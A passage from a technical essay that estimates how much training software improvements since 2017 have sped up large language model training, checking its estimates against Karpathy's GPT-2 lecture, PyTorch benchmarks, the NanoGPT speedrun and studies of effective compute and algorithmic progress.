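GPT-4's central case, at 4.3 years, is well over the limit for a fixed budget, and PaLM's 3.1 years is right at it. OpenAI would also have paid more for the GPT-4 run than the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for buying the whole cluster. It would surely have trained a smaller model. Whether it would have trained GPT-3, at two years and $40 million in the central case, is less clear. A company convinced that scale was the way forward might have paid that, but the 13-billion-parameter model would have cost only $3 million with the same software.

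A factor of 2 or 3 would probably not have changed any of these decisions. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold each year, so ordinary growth in spending could have covered the difference in less than a year. At some factor between 3 and 10, the same model would no longer have been worth paying for. Nobody would therefore have started the PaLM and GPT-4 training runs at the central estimates of their cost.

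The developers would instead have lost time. With compute growing 5-fold a year, a factor of 7.6 delays a developer by 1.3 years and a factor of 17 by 1.7 years, while the low cases amount to about six months. Lee calculates that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. If training were 17 times slower, it could still finish one a month.

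Training a smaller model on more text would have recovered much of the loss from using 2017 software. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* cites an analysis by the company MosaicML in which a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 610 billion tokens, slightly outperforms GPT-3 using 1.1×10^23 FLOP, about a third of the compute. On 1,536 V100s with 2017 software, that run would take about eight months and cost $14 million, or 2.7 times what GPT-3 actually cost. But the finding that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text dates from 2022, so a team short of compute in 2020 would have had to discover it independently.

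## Checking the estimates against measured speedups

Nobody has trained GPT-3 or GPT-4 with 2017 software, but several people have measured parts of the speedup from newer software. The most useful tests keep the chip and the model the same and change only the software. They support the estimates for number formats and fused kernels fairly well. Because they use small models, they can't check the estimates for splitting a model over many chips. Other comparisons measure what it cost to reach the same result in different years, so they also include the effects of better chips, training methods and data.

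### Eleven times faster on one A100

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, rebuilt the smallest version of GPT-2 in the 2024 lecture *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)*. The starting point was plain PyTorch code in FP32. Karpathy then made six changes and timed a training step after each one. The model has 124 million parameters, and each step processes 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens on a single A100. By the 6ND rule, a step needs 1.22×10^13 FLOP, which gives the speeds in the last column:

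| Change | Time per step (ms) | Gain from this change | TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FP32 code | 1,000 | | 12 |
| TF32 for matrix multiplication | 333 | 3.0 | 37 |
| BF16 mixed precision | 300 | 1.1 | 41 |
| torch.compile | 130 | 2.3 | 94 |
| FlashAttention | 96 | 1.35 | 127 |
| Vocabulary padded from 50,257 to 50,304 | 93 | 1.03 | 131 |
| Fused optimizer | 90 | 1.03 | 135 |

The compiler, torch.compile, examines the whole model before running it, so it can fuse simple operations and avoid the slow Python interpreter. Padding the vocabulary from 50,257 to 50,304, a multiple of 128, adds arithmetic but saves time because GPU programs work in blocks whose sizes are powers of two. Karpathy used a pre-release version of PyTorch and says padding would have gained about 30% on version 2.3.1 or earlier.

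Karpathy's full sequence of changes made training 11 times as fast. His plain code ran at 12.2 TFLOP/s, which is 63% of the A100's FP32 peak, and the final version reached 43% of the much higher BF16 peak. The central estimate for GPT-4 assumes that an A100 running old software would reach 11.7 TFLOP/s in FP32, close to the speed of Karpathy's plain code.

TF32 raises the peak for matrix multiplication eightfold but made the step only three times as fast. Karpathy's explanation is that the program still moved 32-bit numbers through memory. The two timings allow a rough split of the original step. If matrix multiplication took M milliseconds in FP32 and an eighth of that in TF32, and everything else took R milliseconds in both, then

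M + R = 1,000 and M/8 + R = 333

so M is about 762 and R about 238. In BF16, multiplication would take 48 milliseconds, which leaves 252 of the 300 for everything else. The last four changes cut that remainder to 42.

How much a change speeds up training therefore depends heavily on the order in which the changes are made. Karpathy's last four changes made the BF16 program 3.3 times as fast. If they had come first, in FP32, multiplication would still have taken 762 milliseconds. Everything else would have taken 42 to 84 milliseconds, depending on how much the 32-bit numbers slowed it, for a total of 804 to 846. The four changes would then have made training only about 1.2 times as fast.

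We can also run this calculation backwards, as we do in the estimates for GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4. Returning the finished program to FP32 would make it about 9 times as slow, and then removing the better kernels would slow it by another factor of 1.2. GPT-4's central case uses factors of 9 and 1.03. The kernel factor is lower because GPT-4 is surely much wider than GPT-2. Switching the finished program to TF32 instead would make it 1.5 to 2 times as slow, and GPT-4's low case uses 1.8.

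These agreements are encouraging but partly lucky, because the split assumes that tensor cores deliver their full theoretical gain on every multiplication, which they rarely do. The lecture's tests cover only the A100, so they provide little evidence about the V100s used to train GPT-3. The best evidence for the V100s is still the 2.6-fold gain that Ott and colleagues got from 16-bit numbers.

PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models with Accelerated Transformers* gives a second measurement of FlashAttention, with a similar result. The test ran nanoGPT, another of Karpathy's small GPT programs, on A100s. A fused attention kernel cut the time per batch from about 143 to 113 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.27 times.

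### Six years of PyTorch on one GPU

Karpathy's plain code called matrix-multiplication routines from 2024, which might be faster than those of 2017. If so, the lecture understates how much speed a team using 2017 software would lose. López-Rauhut and colleagues provide some evidence on this, having repeated their energy-efficiency test on the RTX A6000 with successive versions of PyTorch, from 1.7 (late 2020) to 2.12 (mid-2026).

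Efficiency hardly changed over six years with every optimization switched off. Plain FP32 code seems to have had little room left for improvement by 2020, although the test doesn't go back to 2017.

With the available optimizations switched on, efficiency roughly doubled:

| PyTorch versions | Change in efficiency with optimizations on |
|---|---|
| 1.7 to 1.13 | +27% |
| 1.13 to 2.0 | −25% |
| 1.13 to 2.1 | +43% |
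| 2.1 to 2.2 | +9% |
| 2.2 to 2.12 | Little change |

PyTorch 2.0 introduced torch.compile and FlashAttention, but at first it made training less efficient. The gains since version 1.7 multiply to about 2.0 (1.27 × 1.43 × 1.09), and all of them came by early 2024. Nvidia released the A6000 in December 2020, so software for this card improved for about three years and then stopped. The 1.6-fold gain that Patel and Nishball reported on H100s also came within about a year of that chip coming into wide use. These results fit a ceiling on software gains for each chip better than they fit steady progress.

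Together, mixed precision, compilation and FlashAttention made training on the A6000 more than four times as efficient as plain FP32. That is well below Karpathy's factor of 11, mainly because the A6000's 16-bit peak is only about four times its FP32 peak, compared with 16 times on an A100. Compilation alone improved the FP32 program by about 8%, whereas it made Karpathy's BF16 program 2.3 times as fast. The models and GPUs differ, but the split of Karpathy's timings would predict this contrast.

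Nvidia's Turing GPUs were about five times as efficient as the previous generation, Pascal, partly because only the Turing cards benefited from mixed precision and compilation.

Software updates helped older cards too. López-Rauhut and colleagues modeled a server with an RTX 2080 Ti, a Turing card from 2018, doing a constant amount of training from 2021 to 2026. Their results imply that keeping PyTorch 1.7 throughout would have used about 50% more electricity than installing each useful update.

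### The falling cost of a fixed result

DAWNBench, a contest that began in 2017, asked entrants to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy as cheaply or as quickly as possible. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that within a year of the contest's announcement, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, and the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 10.

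Dividing 184 by 10 leaves a factor of about 18 for everything except the amount of arithmetic. Hernandez and Brown list newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and better utilization, but do not separate their effects. The division is also doubtful because they measured the tenfold reduction on published model designs, not on the contest entries, so the cheapest entry may have cut its arithmetic by more or less than that.

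The training cost in DAWNBench fell many-fold within a year. Chips don't get cheaper that fast, so the original $2,323 program must have been far from the best that existing hardware and ideas allowed. DAWNBench therefore shows how much a contest can improve a first attempt, rather than the value of the techniques invented since 2017.

The best-known comparison for language models covers seven years. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained the full-size GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per TPU per hour, or about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source training program, reached a slightly higher score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Karpathy calculates that the cost fell 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold per year.

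Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* attributes the gains to hardware, software, algorithms and data without giving each a number. Byrnes offers a rough split in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimization on given hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

These factors multiply to 600, but only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, Epoch AI's estimate that FLOP per dollar grows 30% a year. Byrnes chose the others to be plausible and to give the right total, and presents the split as a quick plausibility check. The 2.5 therefore isn't independent evidence about systems engineering, and it also depends on the $43,000 figure being right.

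### Recalculating what software contributed to GPT-2

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), tries to calculate the software gain instead of guessing it. The method compares OpenAI's 2019 training of GPT-2 with a 2024 run in which Karpathy matched it for $672, and divides out the known causes:

software gain = 2019 cost ÷ (2024 cost × gain in peak FLOP/s per dollar × reduction in FLOP)

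Gundlach puts the 2019 cost at up to $50,000, the hardware gain at about 11 and the reduction in FLOP at about 3. The result is 50,000 ÷ (672 × 11 × 3), or roughly 2.25.

Gundlach's estimate of the hardware gain is too high. It divides 1,979 TFLOP/s by $3.44 an hour for an H100, and 420 TFLOP/s by $8 an hour for a TPU v3 device. The 1,979 figure is the H100's FP8 peak, but the fair comparison with a TPU uses the H100's dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s. This correction halves the hardware gain to 5.5 and doubles the software gain to 4.5. Using $43,000 for the 2019 cost lowers the software gain to 3.9.

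The 2019 price may be four times too high. A single TPU v3 chip cannot reach 420 TFLOP/s, since its successor, the TPU v4, has a peak of 275. The 420 figure is the peak of a Cloud TPU v3 device, which contains four chips of about 105 each. If $8 an hour rented a whole device, OpenAI's 32 chips made up eight devices, and the run cost about $10,750. At that rate, Karpathy's $43,000 is correct only if OpenAI used 32 devices, or 128 chips.

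| 2019 hardware and cost | H100 peak used (TFLOP/s) | Software gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's inputs, $50,000 | 1,979 | 2.25 |
| $50,000 | 989 | 4.5 |
| 128 chips, $43,000 | 989 | 3.9 |
| 32 chips, $10,750 | 989 | 1.0 |

Prices cancel out of this calculation, leaving the ratio of the two runs' utilization. Gundlach assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 9.3×10^20 FLOP. Over 168 hours, that is 46% of the peak throughput of 32 chips or 11.5% of the peak of 128. Karpathy's run needed a third as many FLOP. Its $672 paid for 195 H100-hours at $3.44 an hour, so it reached about 45% utilization.

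A utilization of 46% in 2019 would match what PaLM reached in 2022, and DeepMind reached only 32% with Gopher in 2021 on the same type of TPU as GPT-2. The 46% implied by 32 chips therefore looks a little too high, unless OpenAI trained on fewer tokens than assumed. If GPT-2 ran at Gopher's 32%, the software gain would be a factor of 1.4.

The number of tokens is also uncertain. Gundlach assumes about 10 passes through the dataset but quotes Epoch AI's average estimate of about 20. Twenty passes would require over 90% utilization on 32 chips, which is not credible, but 23% on 128 chips, which would imply a software gain of about 2. Gundlach's 2.25 may therefore be close to the true value even though the inputs need correcting, but anything from 1 to 4 fits the evidence. Gundlach also warns that the prices and the number of passes could each be off by a factor of four.

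The same doubt affects Byrnes's split. If GPT-2 cost $10,750 to train, nanochat, at $73, is about 150 times cheaper, not 600. Byrnes's factors for hardware, algorithms and data already multiply to 240, so at least one of them would be too high even if optimization contributed nothing.

A low software gain for GPT-2 would be consistent with the much larger slowdown factors for GPT-3 and GPT-4, because the GPT-2 calculation leaves out the gain from moving from FP32 to 16-bit arithmetic, which is the largest part of the GPT-4 estimate. TPUs multiply in BF16 by default, so OpenAI could already use the 2019 chip's fast arithmetic, and the calculation compares each run with its chip's BF16 peak.

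### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a GPT-2-sized model with about 124 million parameters as fast as possible on eight H100s. Entrants must reach a fixed loss on a fixed dataset, so the hardware and data stay the same while the software and training method change. The starting point was Karpathy's llm.c, which took the equivalent of 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* says the time had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months.

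METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, counts 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The last record took 1.43 minutes, 31 times as fast as the starting point. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP used for each record and concluded that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Everything else, including systems engineering, contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

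METR used Claude Code to classify the records by where each idea came from and how original it was. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0 times, and inventions made for the speedrun 1.6 times. Contributions that METR rates as shallow or moderate account for about 21 of the 31. In the first 20 records, entrants mostly caught up with known research, and later they worked more on optimizers and kernels. This supports one assumption behind the low estimates for GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4, that competent engineers quickly adopt published ideas.

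Some individual records clearly came from systems work. Byrnes reports that upgrading PyTorch made training 9% faster, and METR reports a 30% speedup from adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for efficient attention patterns. Later records introduced a fused kernel for computing the loss and a kernel with better memory access, both credited partly to AI agents.

Together, the PyTorch upgrade and FlexAttention would have raised utilization by more than a factor of 1.1 if neither had reduced the arithmetic. But FlexAttention can skip masked attention scores, so part of its speedup probably counts as a reduction in FLOP instead. The 1.1 is also a net figure, so other changes may have offset larger gains by adding small operations limited by memory speed. It relies on AI estimates of FLOP for dozens of programs, so it is too imprecise to distinguish a true factor of 1.1 from, for example, 1.3.

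Estimates of the total gain since 2019 differ much more. METR cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill that puts it at a factor of 707 on fixed hardware, including the gains from BF16 and FlashAttention, while Gundlach's estimate is about 75. Yet both find that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 each year. The two totals differ by a factor of 9.4, close to the ninefold gain that BF16 gives over FP32 on an A100. Much of the gap may therefore come from the choice of baseline, since Whitfill's analysis counts the switch to BF16 as a software gain, while Gundlach's starts from a TPU that already had it.

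If FLOP efficiency rose by 1.6 to 1.7 times a year for seven years, it rose 27- to 41-fold. Dividing Whitfill's 707 by that leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for doing the same arithmetic faster on the same hardware. This range is higher than the 11 in Karpathy's lecture and close to the central estimate of 17 for GPT-4's slowdown, although the GPT-4 estimate also includes the slowdown from splitting the model.

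### How the starting point and the size of the model affect the result

Software made training 11 times as fast in Karpathy's lecture but only about 1.1 times as fast in the speedrun, although both train a model of the same size and begin with code that Karpathy wrote in 2024. The lecture starts from plain FP32, while the speedrun starts from llm.c, which Gundlach describes as already highly optimized, with fused kernels and FlashAttention.

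The speedrun's starting program, llm.c, used its hardware roughly as efficiently as the final version of the code in Karpathy's lecture. If llm.c needed 10 billion tokens, its 45-minute run used about 35% of the H100s' BF16 peak, compared with 43% for Karpathy's code on an A100. Even at the H100's practical limit of about 80%, llm.c would have been only 2.3 times as fast.

Measuring speedups from an untuned baseline overstates the value of systems work to a large developer, because no company would spend tens of millions of dollars running a program that nobody had tuned. Tuning saves far more money on a large run than on a small one. METR (2026) estimates, from two interviews with leading speedrun contributors, that each further 1% of speed takes about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,500. The whole 86-second speedrun costs about 57 cents at $3 per H100-hour, so a 1% gain saves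 about half a cent per run. The same gain would save $570,000 on GPT-4's reported $57 million training run.

Most people who train small models therefore have little reason to tune their code, and tests that start from untuned code will show large gains. Small gains are also hard to measure. METR had AI agents try to improve the speedrun record, and when it retimed their final programs, all of the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

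Small models have the opposite bias for work on parallelism and reliability, because they gain little from it. At 16 bytes per parameter, the speedrun's model has a training state of 2 gigabytes, which fits easily in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so pipelines and tensor parallelism would save nothing. At Llama 3's rate of one interruption per 1,900 GPU-days, a 45-minute run on eight GPUs would fail about once in 7,600 attempts. In GPT-3's central case, by contrast, splitting the model and recovering from interruptions together multiply the cost by 2.4.

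Gundlach also argues that much of this work lets developers train larger models rather than making small ones cheaper. A benchmark with a fixed, small model cannot measure that benefit. Gundlach finds a larger gap between the gain in time and the gain in FLOP in the speedrun's medium track, which began with a 350-million-parameter model. But the analysis of that track starts from a different baseline, so the model's size may not explain the larger gap.

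Fused kernels can speed up small models more than large ones, though. FlashAttention made Karpathy's model 1.35 times as fast, but the estimate for a model of GPT-3's shape is only 1.05 times. Scaling up a small-model result therefore requires a separate correction for each technique. There is no small-model result for splitting a model across GPUs, and the best measured substitute is the comparison of ZeRO with tensor and pipeline parallelism on A100s.

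## How studies of effective compute count systems work

Most studies of AI progress divide it between more computation and better algorithms, with no separate category for systems engineering. They usually measure computation in FLOP, so a technique that does the same arithmetic faster doesn't count as a better algorithm. Instead, they attribute its benefit to hardware or to growth in training compute. Some well-known estimates define algorithmic progress more loosely and include part of this benefit, so anyone who combines the two kinds of estimate may count the same work twice.

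### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a new training method reaches the same loss as an old one with half the FLOP. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. A run that uses it has effective compute equal to twice its actual FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to reach the same loss.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain from a new training method as a function f of compute. Training with the old method on C FLOP gives the same performance as training with the new method on C ÷ f(C) FLOP. A gain reported as a single number, such as 2, is the value of f at one chosen C. For many small improvements, f is roughly constant, so the choice of C doesn't matter. If f rises with C, the measured gain keeps growing as developers train larger models, even if nobody improves the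 method.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate how fast effective compute grows each year. They start from a scaling law that relates a model's loss L to its parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here E is the loss that no model can avoid, and a, b, α and β are constants. They then replace N and D with effective values that grow over time even when the real ones stay the same:

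N_eff = N × e^(α′t) and D_eff = D × e^(β′t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. With N and D fixed, it grows at the rate α′ + β′.

These equations have no terms for training time, cost or hardware. If FlashAttention makes a run three times as fast, N, D and the loss stay the same, so its compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1. Yet Ho and colleagues begin by listing software frameworks among the algorithmic improvements behind recent progress, and they mention FlashAttention as an example of an innovation. Their fitted equation could capture FlashAttention's effect only indirectly, for instance if the longer training contexts it made possible lowered the loss.

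### Where each technique ends up

Combining these definitions with the cost formula for a training run gives

effective compute = (budget ÷ price per chip-second) × peak throughput × MFU × compute-equivalent gain

The first three factors multiply to give training compute in FLOP. Systems engineering affects those three, but only the last factor counts as algorithmic progress.

| Work | What it raises | Usual heading in a FLOP-based study |
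|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | Peak throughput in the format used | Hardware |
| Fused kernels, better communication, faster recovery | Utilization over the run | Training compute |
| Splitting a model over many chips | The budget that one run can use | Training compute, often as higher spending |
| Better model designs, optimizers and data | Compute-equivalent gain | Algorithms |

Gains from number formats are counted as hardware progress because hardware studies compare peak speeds. The P100's FP32 peak is 10.6 TFLOP/s and the V100's tensor-core peak is 125 TFLOP/s, so chips appear to have improved 11.8-fold. But developers could use the V100's higher peak only after someone had worked out how to train with 16-bit numbers.

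Studies of effective compute don't count work that keeps utilization steady. GPT-3 in 2020 and Beam in 2026 both ran at 21% utilization, so comparing them shows no change, however much engineering it took to maintain that rate on faster chips. According to Byrnes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a company that does this work looks to an outsider as if it has made no algorithmic progress and has simply bought more compute.

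The ability to split a model across GPUs also shows up as growth in compute. GPT-3 has about 125 times as many parameters as the largest model that ordinary data parallelism can train on V100s, so training it on the same number of tokens takes about 125 times the compute. A study of effective compute attributes that whole factor to compute, although a bigger budget would not have been enough without software to split the model.

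Hernandez and Brown recognized this problem in 2020. They attributed part of the growth in compute to "money/parallelization" and explained that the two are linked because, in a fixed time, a researcher is limited both by how many GPUs they can afford and by how many they can use productively on one problem.

### Studies that count FLOP

Hernandez and Brown measured how much arithmetic it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. For each later model, they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it. By 2019 the total had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0, the best model they tested, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass.

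"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" notes that its 44-fold efficiency gain may be too low because it leaves out gains from lower precision, better GPU utilization and better kernels. To estimate growth in effective compute for 2012–2018, the paper multiplies an efficiency gain of 25 by 300,000, the growth in the compute of the largest training runs, and gets 7.5 million. Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, accounts for a factor of 8 of the 300,000, which leaves about 37,500 for money and parallelization. That remainder must also include any improvement in chips beyond Moore's law, such as tensor cores.

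Their figures for translation are less purely counts of FLOP. They estimate that the Transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, using a published training figure for the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that figure from GPU time, assuming about three times the speed that the smaller Transformer really reached, which overstates its compute. If the figure for the 2014 model is a true count of operations, the gain in FLOP was nearer 190 than 61.

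Comparisons with other fields have a similar problem. Hernandez and Brown compare their 16-month doubling time with one of 13 months for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimization problem. But the 13-month figure comes from timing successive versions of commercial programs on the same hardware, so it includes all the work that made the programs run faster, which a FLOP count omits.

Ho and colleagues fitted their equations to 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Extrapolating their central estimate, they get a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2014 and 2023. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold efficiency gain.

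Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most removals increased the compute by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, since multiplying the separate results predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9.

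They attribute most of the missing progress to two changes whose value grows with scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the 2022 finding that developers should train smaller models on more text. Extrapolated to a 2023 training budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the switch contributes a factor of 352 and the finding a factor of 3.7. Everything else they include contributes a factor of 2.6, and multiplying the three gives about 3,360. The two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

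A 3,360-fold gain leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold total unexplained. The gap is probably larger, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000 as covering 2012–2023. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months over those eleven years, the total gain would be about 93,000 and the unexplained factor would be 28.

Gundlach and colleagues exclude FlashAttention and model parallelism from their measure, because FlashAttention saves time without changing the number of FLOP and parallelism makes large runs feasible. But their results imply that systems work can still increase measured algorithmic progress by enabling larger runs, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In their experiments, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for a Transformer and −0.067 for an LSTM. The compute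 an LSTM would need to match a Transformer therefore grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 1.39 (0.093 ÷ 0.067).

GPT-3 would have cost about 7.6 times as much to train with 2017 software in the central case. On a fixed budget, the old software would have cut its compute by a factor of 7.6. Measured in LSTM compute, the reduction would have been a factor of 7.6^1.39, or about 17. A study with an LSTM as its baseline would split this into a factor of 7.6 for compute and a factor of 2.2 for algorithms, although only the software had changed. The 2.2 is rough because it assumes that exponents from tiny models hold at GPT-3's size.

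Errors in estimating compute can also cause researchers to count systems gains as algorithmic progress. Many developers don't publish their FLOP, so researchers estimate it from chip time and an assumed utilization. If utilization doubled between two runs but the researcher assumes 35% for both, the algorithmic gain between them looks twice as large as it was.

### Estimates with broader definitions

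In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, defines "software progress" as the fall in training compute needed for a given capability. Despite the name, this excludes most of the software in systems engineering. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimate is higher than the 2024 one partly because it covers training after the main run, such as training models to reason.

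Ho thinks much of this progress comes from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency, which seems far too much for the differences in their design. Better data can come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Studies usually count only the small model's compute, so distillation appears as a large gain in efficiency.

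Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in a 2025 essay about DeepSeek that the gain was about fourfold a year. In a passage quoted by Willison, he says an advance may be a change to the model or "simply a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware". He measures each advance by how much it lowers the cost of a given result, for instance from $10 million to $5 million, so systems work counts in full.

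The longer extract in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows how Amodei got to 4x a year. He starts from the 1.68x a year in a 2020 paper by his team, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time. He adds that progress has probably sped up since, and that the older figure doesn't account for efficiency and hardware. The increase from 1.68x to 4x therefore reflects both faster progress and a broader definition, and Amodei doesn't say how much comes from each.

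Higher utilization can't account for much of Amodei's rate for long. Raising it from GPT-3's 21% to the practical limit of about 80% would yield a 3.8-fold gain, about one year of progress at that rate. Switching from FP32 to 16-bit numbers on an A100 raises peak throughput 16-fold, equal to two more years, but developers can make that switch only once.

| Estimate | Size | Measured in | Systems work |
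|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 44 times in 2012–2019, or 1.7 a year | FLOP for AlexNet's accuracy | Left out |
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000 times in 2014–2023, or 3 a year | Parameters and tokens for a given loss | Left out by the equations |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3,360 times in 2012–2023, or 2.1 a year | FLOP for a given loss | Left out, but can enter through scale |
| Epoch AI review | 10 times a year | Training compute for a given capability | Left out |
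| Amodei | 4 times a year | Dollars for a given result | Included |

### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes some double counting and gives a hypothetical example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A company's utilization falls when it buys more chips, and its engineers bring it back up. With numbers of chips added, the example works like this:

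| Stage | Chips | Utilization | Training compute per day, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 60% | 1.0 |
| More chips, old software | 20,000 | 40% | 1.33 |
| More chips, improved software | 20,000 | 60% | 2.0 |

If a company's engineers raise training speed by a factor of 1.5 on a new cluster, the company may reasonably call this a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. An outside analyst then estimates that the FLOP used in the company's next run doubled. Multiplying the two figures gives a threefold growth in effective compute, but the true growth is twofold because the FLOP count already includes the gain in speed.

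A speedup from better software can be counted under either compute or algorithms, but not both. If chips improve by a factor of 1.33 and software by 1.5, the total is correct with 1.33 under compute and 1.5 under algorithms, or with 2.0 under compute and no gain under algorithms. Counting the software gain twice every year for four years would overstate the total about fivefold. The 1.5 is hypothetical but not extreme, since ByteDance's improved software was 1.34 times as fast as the older version on 12,288 GPUs.

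The economic model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also makes this mistake possible. The paper studies whether AI systems could speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating. Its estimates assume that an AI model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is defined as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability.

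One suggested simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This appears to be the factor of 707 that METR cites. Doing the same arithmetic faster accounts for a factor of 17 to 26 of that.

Multiplying the full 700 by training compute in FLOP would count the gain from faster software twice, because that gain has already raised the number of FLOP a company can afford. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in their main calculation, which uses Ho and colleagues' rate of 3 times a year.

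### Dividing credit between the chip and the software

Careful accounting prevents double counting, but it can't decide how to divide a gain that needed both a new chip and new software. The move from the P100 to the V100 is a simple case. These are the peak speeds in TFLOP/s:

| | FP32 software | 16-bit software |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| V100 | 15.7 | 125 |

Going from the old chip and software to the new chip and software multiplies the peak by 11.8. If the chip is upgraded first, hardware accounts for a factor of 1.5 (from 10.6 to 15.7) and software for 8 (from 15.7 to 125). If the software is upgraded first, it accounts for a factor of only 2 (from 10.6 to 21.2) and hardware for 5.9 (from 21.2 to 125). Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the tensor cores are useless without 16-bit software, and 16-bit software gains much less without tensor cores.

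Game theory offers a compromise called the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's gain over every possible order of arrival. These gains multiply, so the average is a geometric mean:

hardware = √(1.48 × 5.90) ≈ 3.0

software = √(7.96 × 2.00) ≈ 4.0

The two results multiply to 11.8, so together they account for the whole gain. The method also gives neither contributor extra credit for coming first or last.

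This method assumes that both orders deserve equal weight, whatever happened historically and however likely each one was. The result also depends on how finely we list the contributors. Suppose we split the software into a method for training in 16 bits and a library that runs it on the chip, and neither is any use without the other. There are now six possible orders, and the chip comes last in only two of them. Its share falls to 2.3, and the two pieces of software together get 5.0, even though the chip and the software are the same as before.

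The Shapley value also doesn't measure the effect of removing one part. Removing the 16-bit software from a V100 lowers its speed from 125 to 15.7, a factor of 8. Keeping the software but replacing the V100 with a P100 lowers the speed to 21.2, a factor of 5.9. The Shapley value assigns smaller factors, 4 to the software and 3 to the hardware. The two losses multiply to 47, far more than the total gain of 11.8, because both include the part of the gain that required the software and hardware together.

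The cost of training GPT-3 on V100s with old software should be estimated by comparing the two entries in the V100's row. They differ by a factor of 8 in peak speed, which in practice means a slowdown of about a factor of 3. A Shapley share could be used to divide credit between chip designers and programmers, but it would give the wrong training cost.

Even the figure of 8 is right only if Nvidia would have designed the same chip. If nobody had expected to train in 16 bits, Nvidia might have used the space for faster FP32 circuits instead. The table's four numbers can't show whether it would have, however they are averaged.

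Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the fall in loss between compute and algorithms, attributing 60–95% to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. In their comparison of a 2016 LSTM with GPT-3, they attribute 64% of the improvement to larger models, 25% to more data, and about 11% to better algorithms. Because systems engineering isn't a listed contributor, the 64% includes the value of being able to split a 175-billion-parameter model over many chips, and averaging among the listed contributors can't separate it out.

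Researchers in another field have directly tested new software on old hardware and old software on new hardware. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 study of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Researchers ran 2019 solvers on hardware from about 1999 and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so new solvers made up for old hardware about as well as new hardware made up for old solvers. A comparable test for language models would have to run old training software on thousands of modern GPUs. It would measure the effect of each missing part but would not settle who deserves the credit.

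### How uncertain the rates are

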